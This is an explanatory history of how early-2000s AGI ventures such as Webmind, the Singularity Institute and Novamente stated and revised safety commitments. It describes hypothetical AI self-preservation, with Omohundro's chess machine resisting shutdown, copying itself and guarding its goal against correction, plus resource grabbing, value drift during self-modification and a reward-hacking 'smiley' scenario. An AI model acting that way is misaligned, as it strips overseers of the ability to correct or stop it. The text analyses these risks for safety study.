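# How AGI startups of the 2000s stated and revised their safety commitments

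## The firms, their promises and the surviving records

In the early 2000s a few small, independent companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of domains, as people do. Some of their founders said publicly how they would keep such a machine friendly to people. None of the companies built one, so most of these promises were never tested.

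The definition has stayed fairly stable. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) also defines AGI by its breadth of reasoning. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who founded several of the ventures, contrasted AGI with "narrow AI" in an interview with Nason (2007), explaining that a narrow program can handle only one specialised kind of problem until somebody changes the program itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* credits the term to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Mark Gubrud.

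The safety vocabulary came mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute. He used "Friendly AI" for an AI designed to be good to humans and stay that way, and "Friendliness" for that property. He had planned a short side paper on Friendly AI, but the draft he announced on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was more than twice as long as the rest of the work it belonged to.

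Remaining friendly is the hard part, because Yudkowsky and Goertzel both had in mind a seed AI, the term for an AI that improves its own code to become more intelligent. The program its makers inspected might be quite different a year later. Goertzel (2001) paraphrased the idea in *The Webmind AI Engine*, writing that a Friendly AI would rewrite its source code but not the part that requires it to be friendly.

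### Why a tiny company's intentions seemed to matter

In a hard takeoff, an AI modifies itself and rises very quickly from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. Goertzel described a four-step route to one. First, someone builds a fairly intelligent AI that people can teach and talk to. Second, they teach it about programming languages and algorithms. Third, it learns to write and rewrite simple programs. Fourth, once it has real engineering experience and enough knowledge of AI, it starts improving itself, and the takeoff begins. He guessed that the climb to superhuman intelligence would take a few years, "not minutes", and he named his own team as the most likely to complete the first step.

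Anyone who believed this would expect the usual safeguards to come too late. Governments need time to notice a technology and write rules for it, and competitors need time to catch up, but a takeoff lasting months, or even a few years, would give them very little. Everyone may then have to live with whatever goals the leading program had when it began rewriting itself. So the beliefs of a few dozen people in one office, and their willingness to stop and check, could matter more than any law.

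The argument depends on a fast takeoff that a small team could start. Otherwise, an AGI startup's promises matter about as much as any other startup's. Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when to introduce self-modification. Goertzel thought, though he wasn't certain, that Yudkowsky wanted to introduce it much earlier, perhaps as the way to build the first fairly intelligent AI. The difference matters for safety because Goertzel's route gives the builders a program they can talk to and examine before takeoff.

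### A small circle

Seven organisations account for most of the story:

- Webmind, Goertzel's dot-com company, which began under the name Intelligenesis.
- The Singularity Institute (SIAI), which Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins founded to create Friendly AI and which later changed course.
- Novamente, Goertzel's next AGI company, where friendliness was to be a goal inside the software.
- Adaptive A.I., the company of Peter Voss, whom Goertzel was still describing in April 2001 as a freelance AI theorist.
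- SingularityNET, a later Goertzel venture that offered decentralised control as its protection.
- DeepMind, a London company. One of its founders, Demis Hassabis, told a San Francisco audience in August 2010 that he wanted to build AGI, faltering before he got the word out, according to a magazine article that SPE, a petroleum engineers' society, reposted.
- Vicarious, a Californian company that, like DeepMind, ended up inside Google's corporate group.

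| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Goertzel and Lisa Pazer start Intelligenesis |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| April 2001 | Webmind closes; Yudkowsky circulates his first "Friendly AI" draft |
| 2001 | Novamente and Adaptive A.I. begin |
| 2007 | Goertzel is running Novamente and directing research at the Singularity Institute |
| 2010 | DeepMind and Vicarious begin |
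| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2017 | SingularityNET launches |
| 2022 | Alphabet, Google's parent company, buys Vicarious |

These people knew each other well. They argued on SL4, a mailing list about AGI and its dangers, and wrote for each other's books. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a volume that Goertzel and a former Webmind engineer were editing. The arguments continued a decade later in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director. Because of these ties, agreement between two of them about a promise is weaker confirmation than it looks.

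### Webmind, 1997 to 2001

Webmind came before the other companies, and several later AGI builders worked there. Its founder's memoir, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), is dated 9 April, a week after the company closed. Goertzel recalls that six co-founders set out to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program", with seed money from the family of Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. The money would last about three months, and in the meantime the founders would use pieces of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets.

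Throughout its life, the company planned to fund its thinking machine by selling a product first. In a press release of April 1999, Intelligenesis quoted Goertzel as saying that it needed to focus its applications on finance for the moment while continuing the core AI work. But most investors who admired the Market Predictor didn't invest. The company turned to sorting messages on financial discussion boards, then to classifying documents in general, then to search. Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at UBS, became chief executive in 1999 and invested in the company, as did his associates.

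According to Goertzel, the staff reached 130, including 60 in Brazil. Nason's introduction to the 2007 interview gives "120+". The group building the AI itself peaked at 50 scientists and engineers.

At the start of 2001, the Webmind AI Engine was at version 0.5, the first in which all the modules ran together. It was part of a system of more than 750,000 lines of Java. The engine was hundreds of times too slow to teach seriously, and it had hundreds of interacting parameters that needed tuning. Goertzel called it three-quarters finished, but that estimate is hard to assess because the engine was too slow for anyone to test whether it could learn. With new funding, he expected a first complete version within 18 to 24 months and a version able to rewrite its own source code a couple of years later.

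An overseas media company agreed in the summer of 2000 to invest in Webmind, but withdrew after eight months of negotiations. Goertzel and Siciliano lined up replacement money, but a large part of it fell through when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news. Meanwhile, the dot-com firms that might have bought Webmind's products were laying off staff. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Its Brazilian engineers, who had heard little about the trouble, learned of the closure from a short email.

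Goertzel's memoir contains no promise about safety. His companion article lists six goals for version 1.0 of the AI Engine, such as conversing in simple English and predicting economic data. The goal closest to safety is learning what the program's users prefer. He imagined that the remaining team might finish the program in its spare time and release it onto the Internet "like a Napster with a mind". He attached no condition to the release, even though he took a hard takeoff seriously.

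Goertzel knew about the issue. In an October 2000 mailing-list exchange, which survives in a reply from Yudkowsky (2000), Atkins wrote that Yudkowsky was "working on" Goertzel and hoped Goertzel would start thinking about friendliness more. By the following summer, Yudkowsky (2001) had printed Goertzel's endorsement of *Creating Friendly AI* in the work itself, as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But this praise did not commit Webmind to anything, and the company seems never to have made a safety promise.

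Webmind's staff scattered, and some regrouped. The business plan of Cognitive Bioscience, dated 23 June 2001, describes about a dozen former Webmind staff, led by Goertzel, seeking money to build gene-expression software. Cassio Pennachin, who had run the Brazilian team, and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj went on to work with Goertzel on Novamente. Goertzel's 2002 essay on the morality of AGI already cites a joint work by the three. Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee, stayed in AGI research and later wrote an online history of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Legg also worked at Webmind, nearly a decade before he helped start DeepMind.

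### Four kinds of statement and four outcomes

People tend to call everything a founder says about safety a "commitment", which hides big differences in what the founder has actually taken on.

A belief claim is a statement that AGI will turn out well. It may prove wrong, but it can't be broken like a promise because it commits nobody to anything. For example, Goertzel told Nason in 2007 that he believed people could build AGIs with "much greater ethicality and reliability" than humans.

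A design claim is a statement that the software will have a certain safety property. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), posted to SL4 in March, is a draft book section about a component named the MaximizeFriendliness GoalNode. Goertzel warned readers that he had typed the draft moments before. His description of the component is still more than a belief claim, because someone with access to the code could at least check whether the component exists and what it does.

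In a conduct pledge, a firm states what it will or will not do, such as pausing work at a given point. Goertzel's 2007 plan for Novamente was to build the system, put it in a virtual world and see what happened, while "keeping a very careful eye out for ethical gotchas". This was a very loose pledge, since he specified neither a response nor what would trigger one. He also said the whole plan depended on continued funding.

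An outside check lets someone other than a firm's managers inspect the work, object to it or stop it. By that definition, the Singularity Institute's arrangement with Novamente in 2007 was a division of labour and fell short of a check. Goertzel told Nason that his company was "first and foremost concerned with making the AGI", and that the Institute gave more attention to the broader ethical questions. He mentioned no power for the Institute to halt anything, and he was himself both the Institute's director of research and Novamente's acting chief executive.

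Each commitment can then be classified as kept, reworded, dropped or untested. A firm that pledged to stop at a certain test result, and stopped when it got that result, would have kept its commitment. A firm that promised an outside review, then cancelled it without replacing it, would have dropped its commitment.

A commitment can also change more subtly, through rewording. In 2002 Goertzel described a goal of maximising Friendliness. By 2012 his stated aim was weaker, and arguably more honest. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness in advanced AGI, and offered ways to make it more likely.

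"Untested" means that the situation a commitment was made for never arose. Goertzel expected the goal component to matter most once a Novamente system outpaced its human mentors, and no Novamente system ever did, so that design claim is both reworded and untested. Because an untested commitment gives no evidence of what the software or the firm would have done, it can't be counted as even partly kept.

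### What the records are, and how they mislead

The evidence consists of mailing-list archives, essays on founders' websites, archived company pages, interviews, press coverage and a few legal filings. The filings cover ownership and money but seldom mention safety. Nearly all the evidence of what a firm promised comes from what its founder chose to write.

Webmind's collapse shows that the account of a firm's failure can depend on which records survive, even when the founder is candid. In announcing its likely bankruptcy in April 2001, Webmind blamed only its overseas investor, who pulled out while arranging to wire the money. In his memoir from the same month, Goertzel also cited the second failed round, mounting debts, weak marketing and a sales approach that took too long to fix. Someone who found only the announcement would think the company had simply been unlucky. Neither document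 gives the investor's side.

Press coverage is of limited help because reporters relied on the same few people. John Rogers, in the trade press, attributes his account of the technology to the company. He says Pazer discovered Goertzel through a website about Goertzel's AI research, but Goertzel remembers that she found his unfinished fiction first. Corrections to the press survive by luck, as with Yudkowsky's reaction to an April 2001 article on Friendly AI. It exists as an excerpt that the journalist, Declan McCullagh, made and sent to his own list, and that Eugene Leitl (2001) then forwarded to another.

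Dates can mislead too. *Creating Friendly AI* identifies Goertzel as Webmind's chief technology officer, in a version launched ten weeks after Webmind closed.

Missing web pages are the easiest evidence to misread. When a company's safety statement disappears from the web, the managers may have changed their minds, or someone may have stopped paying for the domain. Even the surviving SL4 archive has moved. In 2001 a list member named Paul was directing people to a different address from the one readers use now. It is fair to call a promise dropped only if someone at the firm said so or acted against it. Otherwise, its fate is unknown.

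The surviving records are also biased toward founders who wrote a lot. Goertzel published far more than his peers, including half-finished drafts and regrets, so most of the examples of changed promises are his. No archive can correct this bias, because founders who wrote almost nothing down left no record of any changes they made.

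## Two organisations that put safety research before building

The Singularity Institute set the strictest safety standard of the period. Its founders meant to build a seed AI themselves, but by 2010 its researchers had given up practical AGI work for theory. Self-Aware Systems, a small organisation in Palo Alto run by Steve Omohundro, also ended up studying safety, though its original aim is much less clear.

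### One goal at the top

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the standard as a design for an AI that the Institute had not yet begun to program. In this design, an AI values a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal. A Friendly AI has one supergoal, Friendliness, so it tries to improve itself, for instance, only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

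Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of how value passes from goal to subgoal. If an AI rates taking some action at 23.75 and not taking it at 8.94, the action is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. Subgoals have no value of their own, so if the action's worth later falls to 10.06, the event's worth falls to 8.35.

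Yudkowsky insisted that Friendliness does not overrule the AI's other goals. If it did, the AI could have a harmful goal that Friendliness would have to hold back. In his design, the AI has no reason to take an action that doesn't serve Friendliness. He also told programmers never to promote one of their own subgoals to a supergoal. If they wanted the AI to concentrate on improving itself, he said, they should work out why they wanted that and give the AI the reason.

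### Why the goal was supposed to survive

Yudkowsky's explanation of why a seed AI would leave its Friendliness goal alone when it rewrote itself goes like this:

1. The AI judges every possible action, including a change to its own code, by the goals it has now.
2. It knows that its future behaviour will depend on its future goals.
3. It therefore predicts that adding an unfriendly goal would lead to unfriendly behaviour.
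4. Its present goals rate that behaviour as bad, so it doesn't make the change.

The same reasoning made him distrust built-in prohibitions. He expected a mature AI to eventually notice and remove any rule that it couldn't justify from its own goals. A feature that the AI would have invented anyway would be stable. For example, if someone replaced its sorting algorithm with a slower one, it would restore the faster one as soon as it noticed. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The programmers therefore had to make an AI that wanted to be Friendly, because they couldn't force one that didn't.

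The argument depends on the AI having the right goal before it can rewrite itself and accurately predicting the effects of its own edits. By the same argument, an AI with a bad goal would protect it just as carefully.

Yudkowsky saw that last problem, and much of the document is about it. The software did not exist, but in his design the AI would treat its idea of Friendliness as uncertain and its programmers' statements as evidence about the right answer. It would also learn the reasoning behind those statements, so that it could spot a programmer's mistake. It would regard its own code as something that fallible people wrote, and correct it where they had gone wrong. He thought an AI built this way could handle any moral problem a human could, but he called that conclusion "very tentative".

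### A brake, and an easier standard for companies

One of Yudkowsky's proposals, which needed no new theory, was that every self-improving program should keep a count of the improvements it made to itself. In his example, a program that normally makes about 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself once it had made 50,000 that no programmer had approved. If the count still reached 51,000, the program would save its state and shut down.

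He called the counter a makeshift measure. It would miss a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements, and a program able to understand its own code might delete the counter as a bug. Still, it specified a trigger and a response, unlike Goertzel's 2007 pledge.

Yudkowsky asked less of companies than of the Institute, which as a nonprofit could add safeguards long before it needed them. He advised a company that seriously expected its AI to surpass humans to build each structural safeguard one step before it became necessary. For the moral content, the company could start with the tenth that would provide nine-tenths of the benefit. He accepted that a business wouldn't want its data-mining software arguing with the chief executive about layoffs.

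Yudkowsky also hoped that the Institute would one day employ a "Friendship Evangelist", someone outside its own AI team who could sign confidentiality agreements and advise other projects. The Evangelist would not have been a full outside check, having no power to stop anyone's work. If a project entered a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted its staff to call the Evangelist, and he wanted the Evangelist to tell no one else, not even him. He opposed regulation and review boards because he expected them to enforce whichever rules sounded most plausible.

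### Hibbard's critique

The Institute also published a much shorter set of Guidelines on Friendly AI, with design recommendations for developers. One was that an AI should model the process that had created it and judge which parts of that process were valid. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, posted a critique to SL4 and another AGI mailing list in May 2003.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected most strongly to the guidelines' politics. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to build them to serve their owners' values, such as profit or military power. He thought only a public movement and a regulator could prevent this, and the Institute wanted neither.

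Hibbard's technical objections supported his political one. He argued that the recommendations used words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy owner could define them to suit itself. The full definition of Friendliness required an AI to analyse what humans have in common, which only a superintelligence could do, and the Institute hadn't specified which values should guide the AI before it reached that level. Hibbard also thought that the theory relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities as evidence arrives) and neglected learning from experience.

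Yudkowsky replied the next day and conceded a lot about the definitions. *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete", he wrote, and he found it alarming that he didn't yet have a full specification. He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch. This was a damaging admission about guidelines for other developers, since the people who most needed them couldn't safely use them.

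Yudkowsky conceded nothing on politics. In his view, anyone who thought the main question was whose orders an AI should follow didn't understand AI well enough to make one obey. Such people might destroy the world by accident, but they wouldn't rule it. When Hibbard predicted that rich organisations would buy up the important ideas, Yudkowsky answered that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price". This conduct pledge counts as untested, because there is no sign that anyone ever made an offer.

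Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 11 May that developers should make an AI safe through its basic values and interfere with its reasoning only to make sure it was accurate. He wanted those values to start from simple measures of human happiness. He thought a machine could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that its understanding would grow richer as it learned, much as a baby's love for its mother does.

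Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI just as well. The AI would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. He made the same argument five years later in *Magical Categories*, using molecular smiley faces as the example. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions very accurately. But accuracy on existing faces doesn't determine what the machine will count as a face once it can manufacture new ones, and Hibbard's proposal needed to address that.

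Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed, since regulation and peer review could help only if there was no hard takeoff. In a message to Yudkowsky and the list on 26 May, Hibbard accepted that timing mattered. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, with years or decades more before superintelligence. He didn't want regulation to start until some project had made a breakthrough, because he thought it would only get in the way before then.

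The Institute eventually fixed part of what Hibbard had complained about. In *SIAI CV critique*, a response to its later theory of "Collective Volition", he granted that the undefined terms were gone but still thought the Institute was ignoring politics.

### From building to waiting

In 2001 the Institute's stated goal was "the deliberate creation of a self-improving seed AI", and Yudkowsky expected to be lead researcher when coding began. *Creating Friendly AI* gave several reasons not to wait. He estimated that the safety work would take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI. He argued that faster computers would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, so delay would only make things worse. Even a deliberate slowdown in the middle of a takeoff had to be brief, or a less careful project might overtake it.

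In autumn 2008, Yudkowsky described his change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In late 2002, he wrote, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He had since acknowledged the problem of Friendly AI, but had never really believed that he could fail at it. He decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code", although people in the AGI field lose a lot of status by saying so. His new rule was that he would not proceed until he knew it was safe.

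He also rejected his old argument about rivals. He thought AGI researchers found it easy to imagine someone else building AGI first, and much harder to imagine killing everyone through their own mistake. Being more careful than the others did not make a project safe, because the problem might be too hard for all of them.

Under the essay, a commenter whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg argued against waiting. The commenter said that anyone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that anyone who waits for a solution is unlikely to be first, because Friendliness will probably take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI will take to build. The other reader replied that there was no point in being first to a bad outcome, though they conceded that work on AGI might produce useful insights. The reply is a good answer to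 the worry about losing the race, but it leaves the worry about theorising without a design mostly unanswered.

The Institute changed course more slowly than its founder. By June 2006, Yudkowsky was offering a newer chapter, instead of the 2001 design, as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". Reason (2007) reported that the Institute's chief goal was to make sure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly, whoever created it. Yet in 2008 the Institute was still helping to fund AGI development through Goertzel's OpenCog project. Its support shrank after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader.

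By October 2010 the Institute had stopped work on building AGI. Goertzel wrote that its research group was "not currently trying to do any practical AGI work", in an essay republished by IEET, a technology ethics organisation. He blamed what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of safety will very probably wipe out humanity. He reasoned that people who fully accepted this idea shouldn't build AGI or even publish theories about how to build it.

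Goertzel thought the idea was wrong. He had found no clear argument for it, and he doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and then decide whether to continue or pause. He therefore had no reason to flatter the Institute, and as one of its advisers and its former director of research, he was well placed to know whether it was building anything.

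Safety concern, lack of money and slow progress are all plausible explanations for the change. The evidence is best for safety concern, because Yudkowsky gave it as his reason and was already treating the unfinished theory as urgent in his 2003 reply to Hibbard, written only months after the change. But his account also describes slow progress. "I don't know how to do this yet" is about ability as well as danger, and someone who can't build an AGI gives up little by promising not to build one.

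The Institute was short of money, and in 2001 it could only hope to afford its one Evangelist. A reader of the 2008 essay quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would gladly share his ideas for enhancing human intelligence if someone put up at least $100 million a year. He thought society wasn't paying enough attention to fund such work, so money affected which field he chose. Lack of money is a weaker explanation for why the Institute stopped building, because it found some money for OpenCog in 2008 and later decided the project was outside its focus.

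The Institute therefore dropped its plan to build a seed AI. It kept its later resolution to put theory first at least until January 2012, when Muehlhauser and Goertzel began a dialogue whose introduction describes the Institute as a nonprofit "studying AGI safety". A working design that looked profitable or seemed likely to beat a rival's would have tested that resolution harder, but the Institute never had one.

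### Self-Aware Systems and the chess machine

Omohundro has a doctorate in physics and taught computer science at the University of Illinois. He also designed programming languages and wrote the 3D graphics system for the mathematical software Mathematica. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that an AI doesn't need a hostile goal to be dangerous. Its main example is a machine that somebody builds only to play good chess. Suppose that the machine can reason about the world, plan ahead and change its own program. The argument then runs as follows:

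1. The machine picks whatever actions it expects to lead to the most success at chess. A better program would win more games, so it has a reason to improve itself.
2. If its preferences conflict, it will waste effort working against itself. It therefore has a reason to turn them into one consistent measure of success and act on that.
3. If someone changed its goal to something other than chess, it would win fewer games in future. So it has a reason to protect the goal from change.
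4. It could give itself a perfect score by tampering with its own record of wins, but its present goal is to win real games, so it has a reason to guard against that too.
5. It can't play while it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, or to make copies of itself elsewhere.
6. More computing power, energy and materials would help it to play better or more often. Nothing in its goal tells it to care who owns them.

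Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless the designers deliberately counteracted them. In 2001, Yudkowsky had relied on the third, an AI's tendency to protect its goals, to keep an AI Friendly. In the chess machine, the same tendency stops people from correcting a carelessly chosen goal.

Omohundro's drives are a problem for systems that can represent themselves as part of the world, which is what AGI builders wanted to create. An ordinary chess program, however well it plays, can't plan to stop someone from unplugging it, because its model contains only positions on a board. Omohundro was describing how systems with that ability would behave by default, and he was fairly optimistic that careful design could change this.

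It is harder to say whether he had tried to build such a system. Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Intelligent Technologies*, a web page from 2015 or later, describes the organisation as "a Palo Alto think tank" that works to make intelligent technologies beneficial. It recommends mathematical proof and new cryptographic techniques for keeping AI systems under control. It also mentions ten years of talks and papers, which would take the work back to about 2005. Danaylov (2014) introduces him in nearly the same words in *Steve Omohundro*, an interview post dated 30 January. This is the earliest dated use of "think tank" found, but the wording may be later than the date, because the post was last modified in 2024.

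Neither source mentions a product, a customer or an earlier life as a software company. The oldest talk that Self-Aware Systems lists, given at Stanford in October 2007, was called "Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Computing". That title would suit either a company developing self-improving software or a researcher worried about other people's software. It is therefore unconfirmed that Self-Aware Systems began as a developer, and any change of direction has no known date.

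It is unclear whether Omohundro stopped building because of his own argument. The 2008 paper gave him a reason to stop, but the website could look the same if he had run out of money or his software hadn't worked. He made no known statement, like Yudkowsky's of 2008, that would settle the matter.

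## Novamente: friendliness as a goal inside the software

Goertzel kept building Novamente, and between 2002 and 2004 he described how friendliness might work as a goal inside its software, naming the components involved. In the same documents he explained why it might fail.

### A worry older than the company

The worry goes back to January 2001, when Webmind was still running and Goertzel was arguing with Yudkowsky by email about whether friendly AIs would stay friendly. He posted parts of the exchange online in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001). Goertzel accepted that AIs would probably lack human aggression and jealousy, but he feared they would grow indifferent to people. He expected most AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people, just as most people find other people more interesting than computers. If Friendliness were one weighted goal among many, he thought its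 weight would gradually fall, until being friendly to humans was perhaps "number 5,347 on their priority list".

He also argued from his experiments with genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed and select candidate solutions over many generations. The starting population had hardly mattered. The process kept ending in states with what he called large basins of attraction, meaning that many different starting points led to them. If indifference to humans had a larger basin than warmth did, random changes would eventually make a population of AIs indifferent.

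Yudkowsky replied that evolution needs imperfect copying. He asked why a Friendly AI would want to copy itself, or let Friendliness change in the copies. Goertzel answered that an AI might not be able to predict what a change to itself would do, so it would make a clone with the change and see what happened. Yudkowsky suggested making the first self-copying AIs Friendly enough to ensure Friendliness in their offspring. Goertzel thought the first ones probably would be, but he doubted that the "99'th generation after that" would be.

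Genetic algorithms are a weak analogy for a self-modifying AI, because they vary their candidates blindly, whereas the AI would choose its own edits. Goertzel's later version of the argument doesn't depend on evolution.

### The MaximizeFriendliness goal

That version appeared in the SL4 post of 8 March 2002. Yudkowsky had asked for a description of Novamente's goal system, and Ben Goertzel replied that he still hadn't written one because that part was hard to explain in isolation. He offered a short section on Friendly AI from the company's unfinished book.

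Novamente stored its knowledge as a network of nodes joined by links. A GoalNode represented a goal, and the MaximizeFriendliness GoalNode represented something "very close" to Yudkowsky's Friendliness. Unlike Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI, Novamente had no built-in hierarchy with one goal at the top. Goertzel thought the right parameter settings could produce nearly the same effect, in two steps:

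1. Constantly pump activation to the MaximizeFriendliness GoalNode. Activation is roughly a node's share of the system's attention, so the system would pursue this goal avidly.
2. Encourage the system to form inheritance links from its other goals to MaximizeFriendliness. An inheritance link marks one thing as a kind of another. A goal such as answering someone's question would then count as one way of being Friendly.

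As the links built up, the other goals would become subgoals of Friendliness, and the network would come to resemble Yudkowsky's hierarchy.

The resulting goal system would only resemble Yudkowsky's design, though, because a goal that hadn't yet acquired its link to Friendliness could presumably still influence Novamente. Friendliness would have to win by being more active, and Yudkowsky's design was meant to avoid that kind of contest. Goertzel also gave no figures for how much activation was enough, or how many goals needed links, so even someone with the code would have had trouble checking that Friendliness dominated.

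### How the goal might drift

Goertzel then explained why even a dominant Friendliness goal might not last. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will modify itself in Friendly ways. Goertzel saw a "major weak point" in this:

1. The AI rewrites itself, intending to stay Friendly.
2. It makes a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. Goertzel thought this almost inevitable at some point.
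3. It plans its next rewrite using the slightly worse judgement.
4. Further mistakes may build on the first, and the AI may not notice, because the faculty it would use to notice them is the one that has got worse.

He also considered that, even without mistakes, the AI's idea of Friendliness might shift a little each time it successfully rewrote itself. As he understood it, Yudkowsky expected that an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification would reason too well for either problem to matter. "Our intuition is not so clear on this point," he wrote.

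Goertzel thought it would be extremely difficult to give the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially, because a concept in Novamente got its meaning from its relations to a huge number of other nodes and links. Even if the programmers froze the Friendliness node itself, its meaning would change when the system rewrote the nodes around it. A superhuman Novamente might find a way to hold the meaning constant, but perhaps only after the meaning had already drifted.

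His own proposal was to have an advanced Novamente live in a community of friendly humans, so that it would be more likely to keep a human-like idea of Friendliness. He reasoned that people who often interact tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, which he called "a key aspect of culture". He thought this method might be the only one that worked, but added that it was "not a demonstrable panacea" either.

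A toy example with invented numbers shows what regular contact could do. Let the error be the gap between the AI's idea of Friendliness and its makers' idea, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1.0 means the two have nothing left in common. Each rewrite adds 0.01. Without correction, the error reaches 1.0 after 100 rewrites. Now suppose that before each rewrite, contact with people removes a tenth of the error that has accumulated so far:

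new error = 0.9 × old error + 0.01

The error goes from 0.01 to 0.019 to 0.0271, and eventually settles near 0.1. At that level people remove 0.01 each time, which is exactly what the next rewrite puts back. In general, the error settles at the amount added per rewrite divided by the fraction removed, so weak correction achieves much less:

| Illustration: share of error removed each time | After 10 rewrites | After 50 | After 100 | Long run |
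|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Keeps growing |
| One hundredth | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| One tenth | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The biggest assumption is that the system still accepts correction. If it stopped accepting it after the fiftieth rewrite, the error would climb again, from about 0.1 to 1.0 over roughly 90 more rewrites. The system would also be much more capable by then.

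The example also assumes that people get a turn before every rewrite, which they might not in a hard takeoff. And it treats the people as a fixed standard, but if minds that talk to each other converge on shared definitions, a very persuasive AI could pull its human friends towards its own idea of Friendliness without anyone seeing a problem.

The assumption of a steady 0.01 error per rewrite could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the errors pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical total after 100 uncorrected rewrites would be only about 0.1. The errors add up only if something pushes them in the same direction, as Goertzel supposed in his argument about indifference. But an AI with worse judgement might make worse mistakes. If each rewrite also enlarged the existing error by 5%, the uncorrected total would pass 1.0 on the 37th rewrite.

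### Pleasure, and values that are easy or hard to wire in

Two months later, Goertzel (2002) published a longer essay, *Thoughts on AI Morality*, with a different design. Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of a PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the chemical and electrical signals that produce pleasure in the human brain. Because different activities bring satisfaction over different periods, the system would have to develop many subgoals, some with no obvious connection to pleasure.

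The system's priorities therefore depended on what satisfied the PleasureNode. Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AGI to have into two groups. He called a value "Easy" if a program could measure mathematically how far a situation fulfilled it. By his account, Novamente's PleasureNode already responded to three Easy values: creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, and preserving old patterns that had been useful to the system.

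Another Easy value was the system's own health. He thought an AGI could, in principle, work out that it should look after itself because that would help it do good. But his team's early prototypes had needed self-maintenance as an explicit goal. A program has to treat using up all the available memory as bad immediately, without deriving this from the welfare of the universe. He thought it might be possible to remove the goal later.

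The "Hard" values concerned life and happiness, including the happiness of humans. Nobody could write code that told Novamente to feel pleasure when the people around it were happy, because it had no idea how to recognise a happy person. Goertzel considered two ways round this:

- **Wiring.** The engineers could wait until a mature Novamente had formed its own concept of human happiness, then connect that concept to the PleasureNode. But the system would store the concept across many nodes and links, so they would have trouble finding it and might alter it by connecting it. He also thought a later self-modification would be relatively likely to undo the connection.
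- **Training.** Teachers could have a direct way of raising the system's pleasure. If they used it repeatedly when the system was with living beings and happy people, it would learn to value them.

Goertzel expected training to work better. But it was much more likely to succeed if the system could see and hear the signs of life and emotion, and Novamente couldn't. He was putting off that perception work "at least for a couple years". So in May 2002, none of the values he described as already wired in concerned people. He acknowledged the risk that a system could become superhumanly intelligent without ever learning to tell whether a human was happy. It might care only about mathematics, astronomical data and other AIs.

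### Why put the abstract values on top?

Goertzel had a reason for this order besides convenience. He believed that complex systems, including minds, tend to organise themselves as a "dual network", in which a hierarchy of concepts overlaps with a web of sideways connections. More abstract concepts sit higher in the hierarchy, and the parts of the mind that handle them control the parts that handle more specific ones.

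If that was right, a self-modifying AI would rearrange its values until the abstract ones were on top. "Be good to humans" is a fairly specific value, so an AI that started with it at the top would go through a "total upheaval" of its values. An AI that started with abstract values at the top would have less reason to rearrange them. Goertzel added that a radically nonhuman AI would find a special concern for humans unnatural.

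He offered human morality as evidence. Nearly all cultures value human life, but they disagree about capital punishment and abortion, so the general value seems to last longer than the rules people derive from it. He therefore expected the Easy values to drift least, the Hard values more, and narrower rules such as "be good to humans" most.

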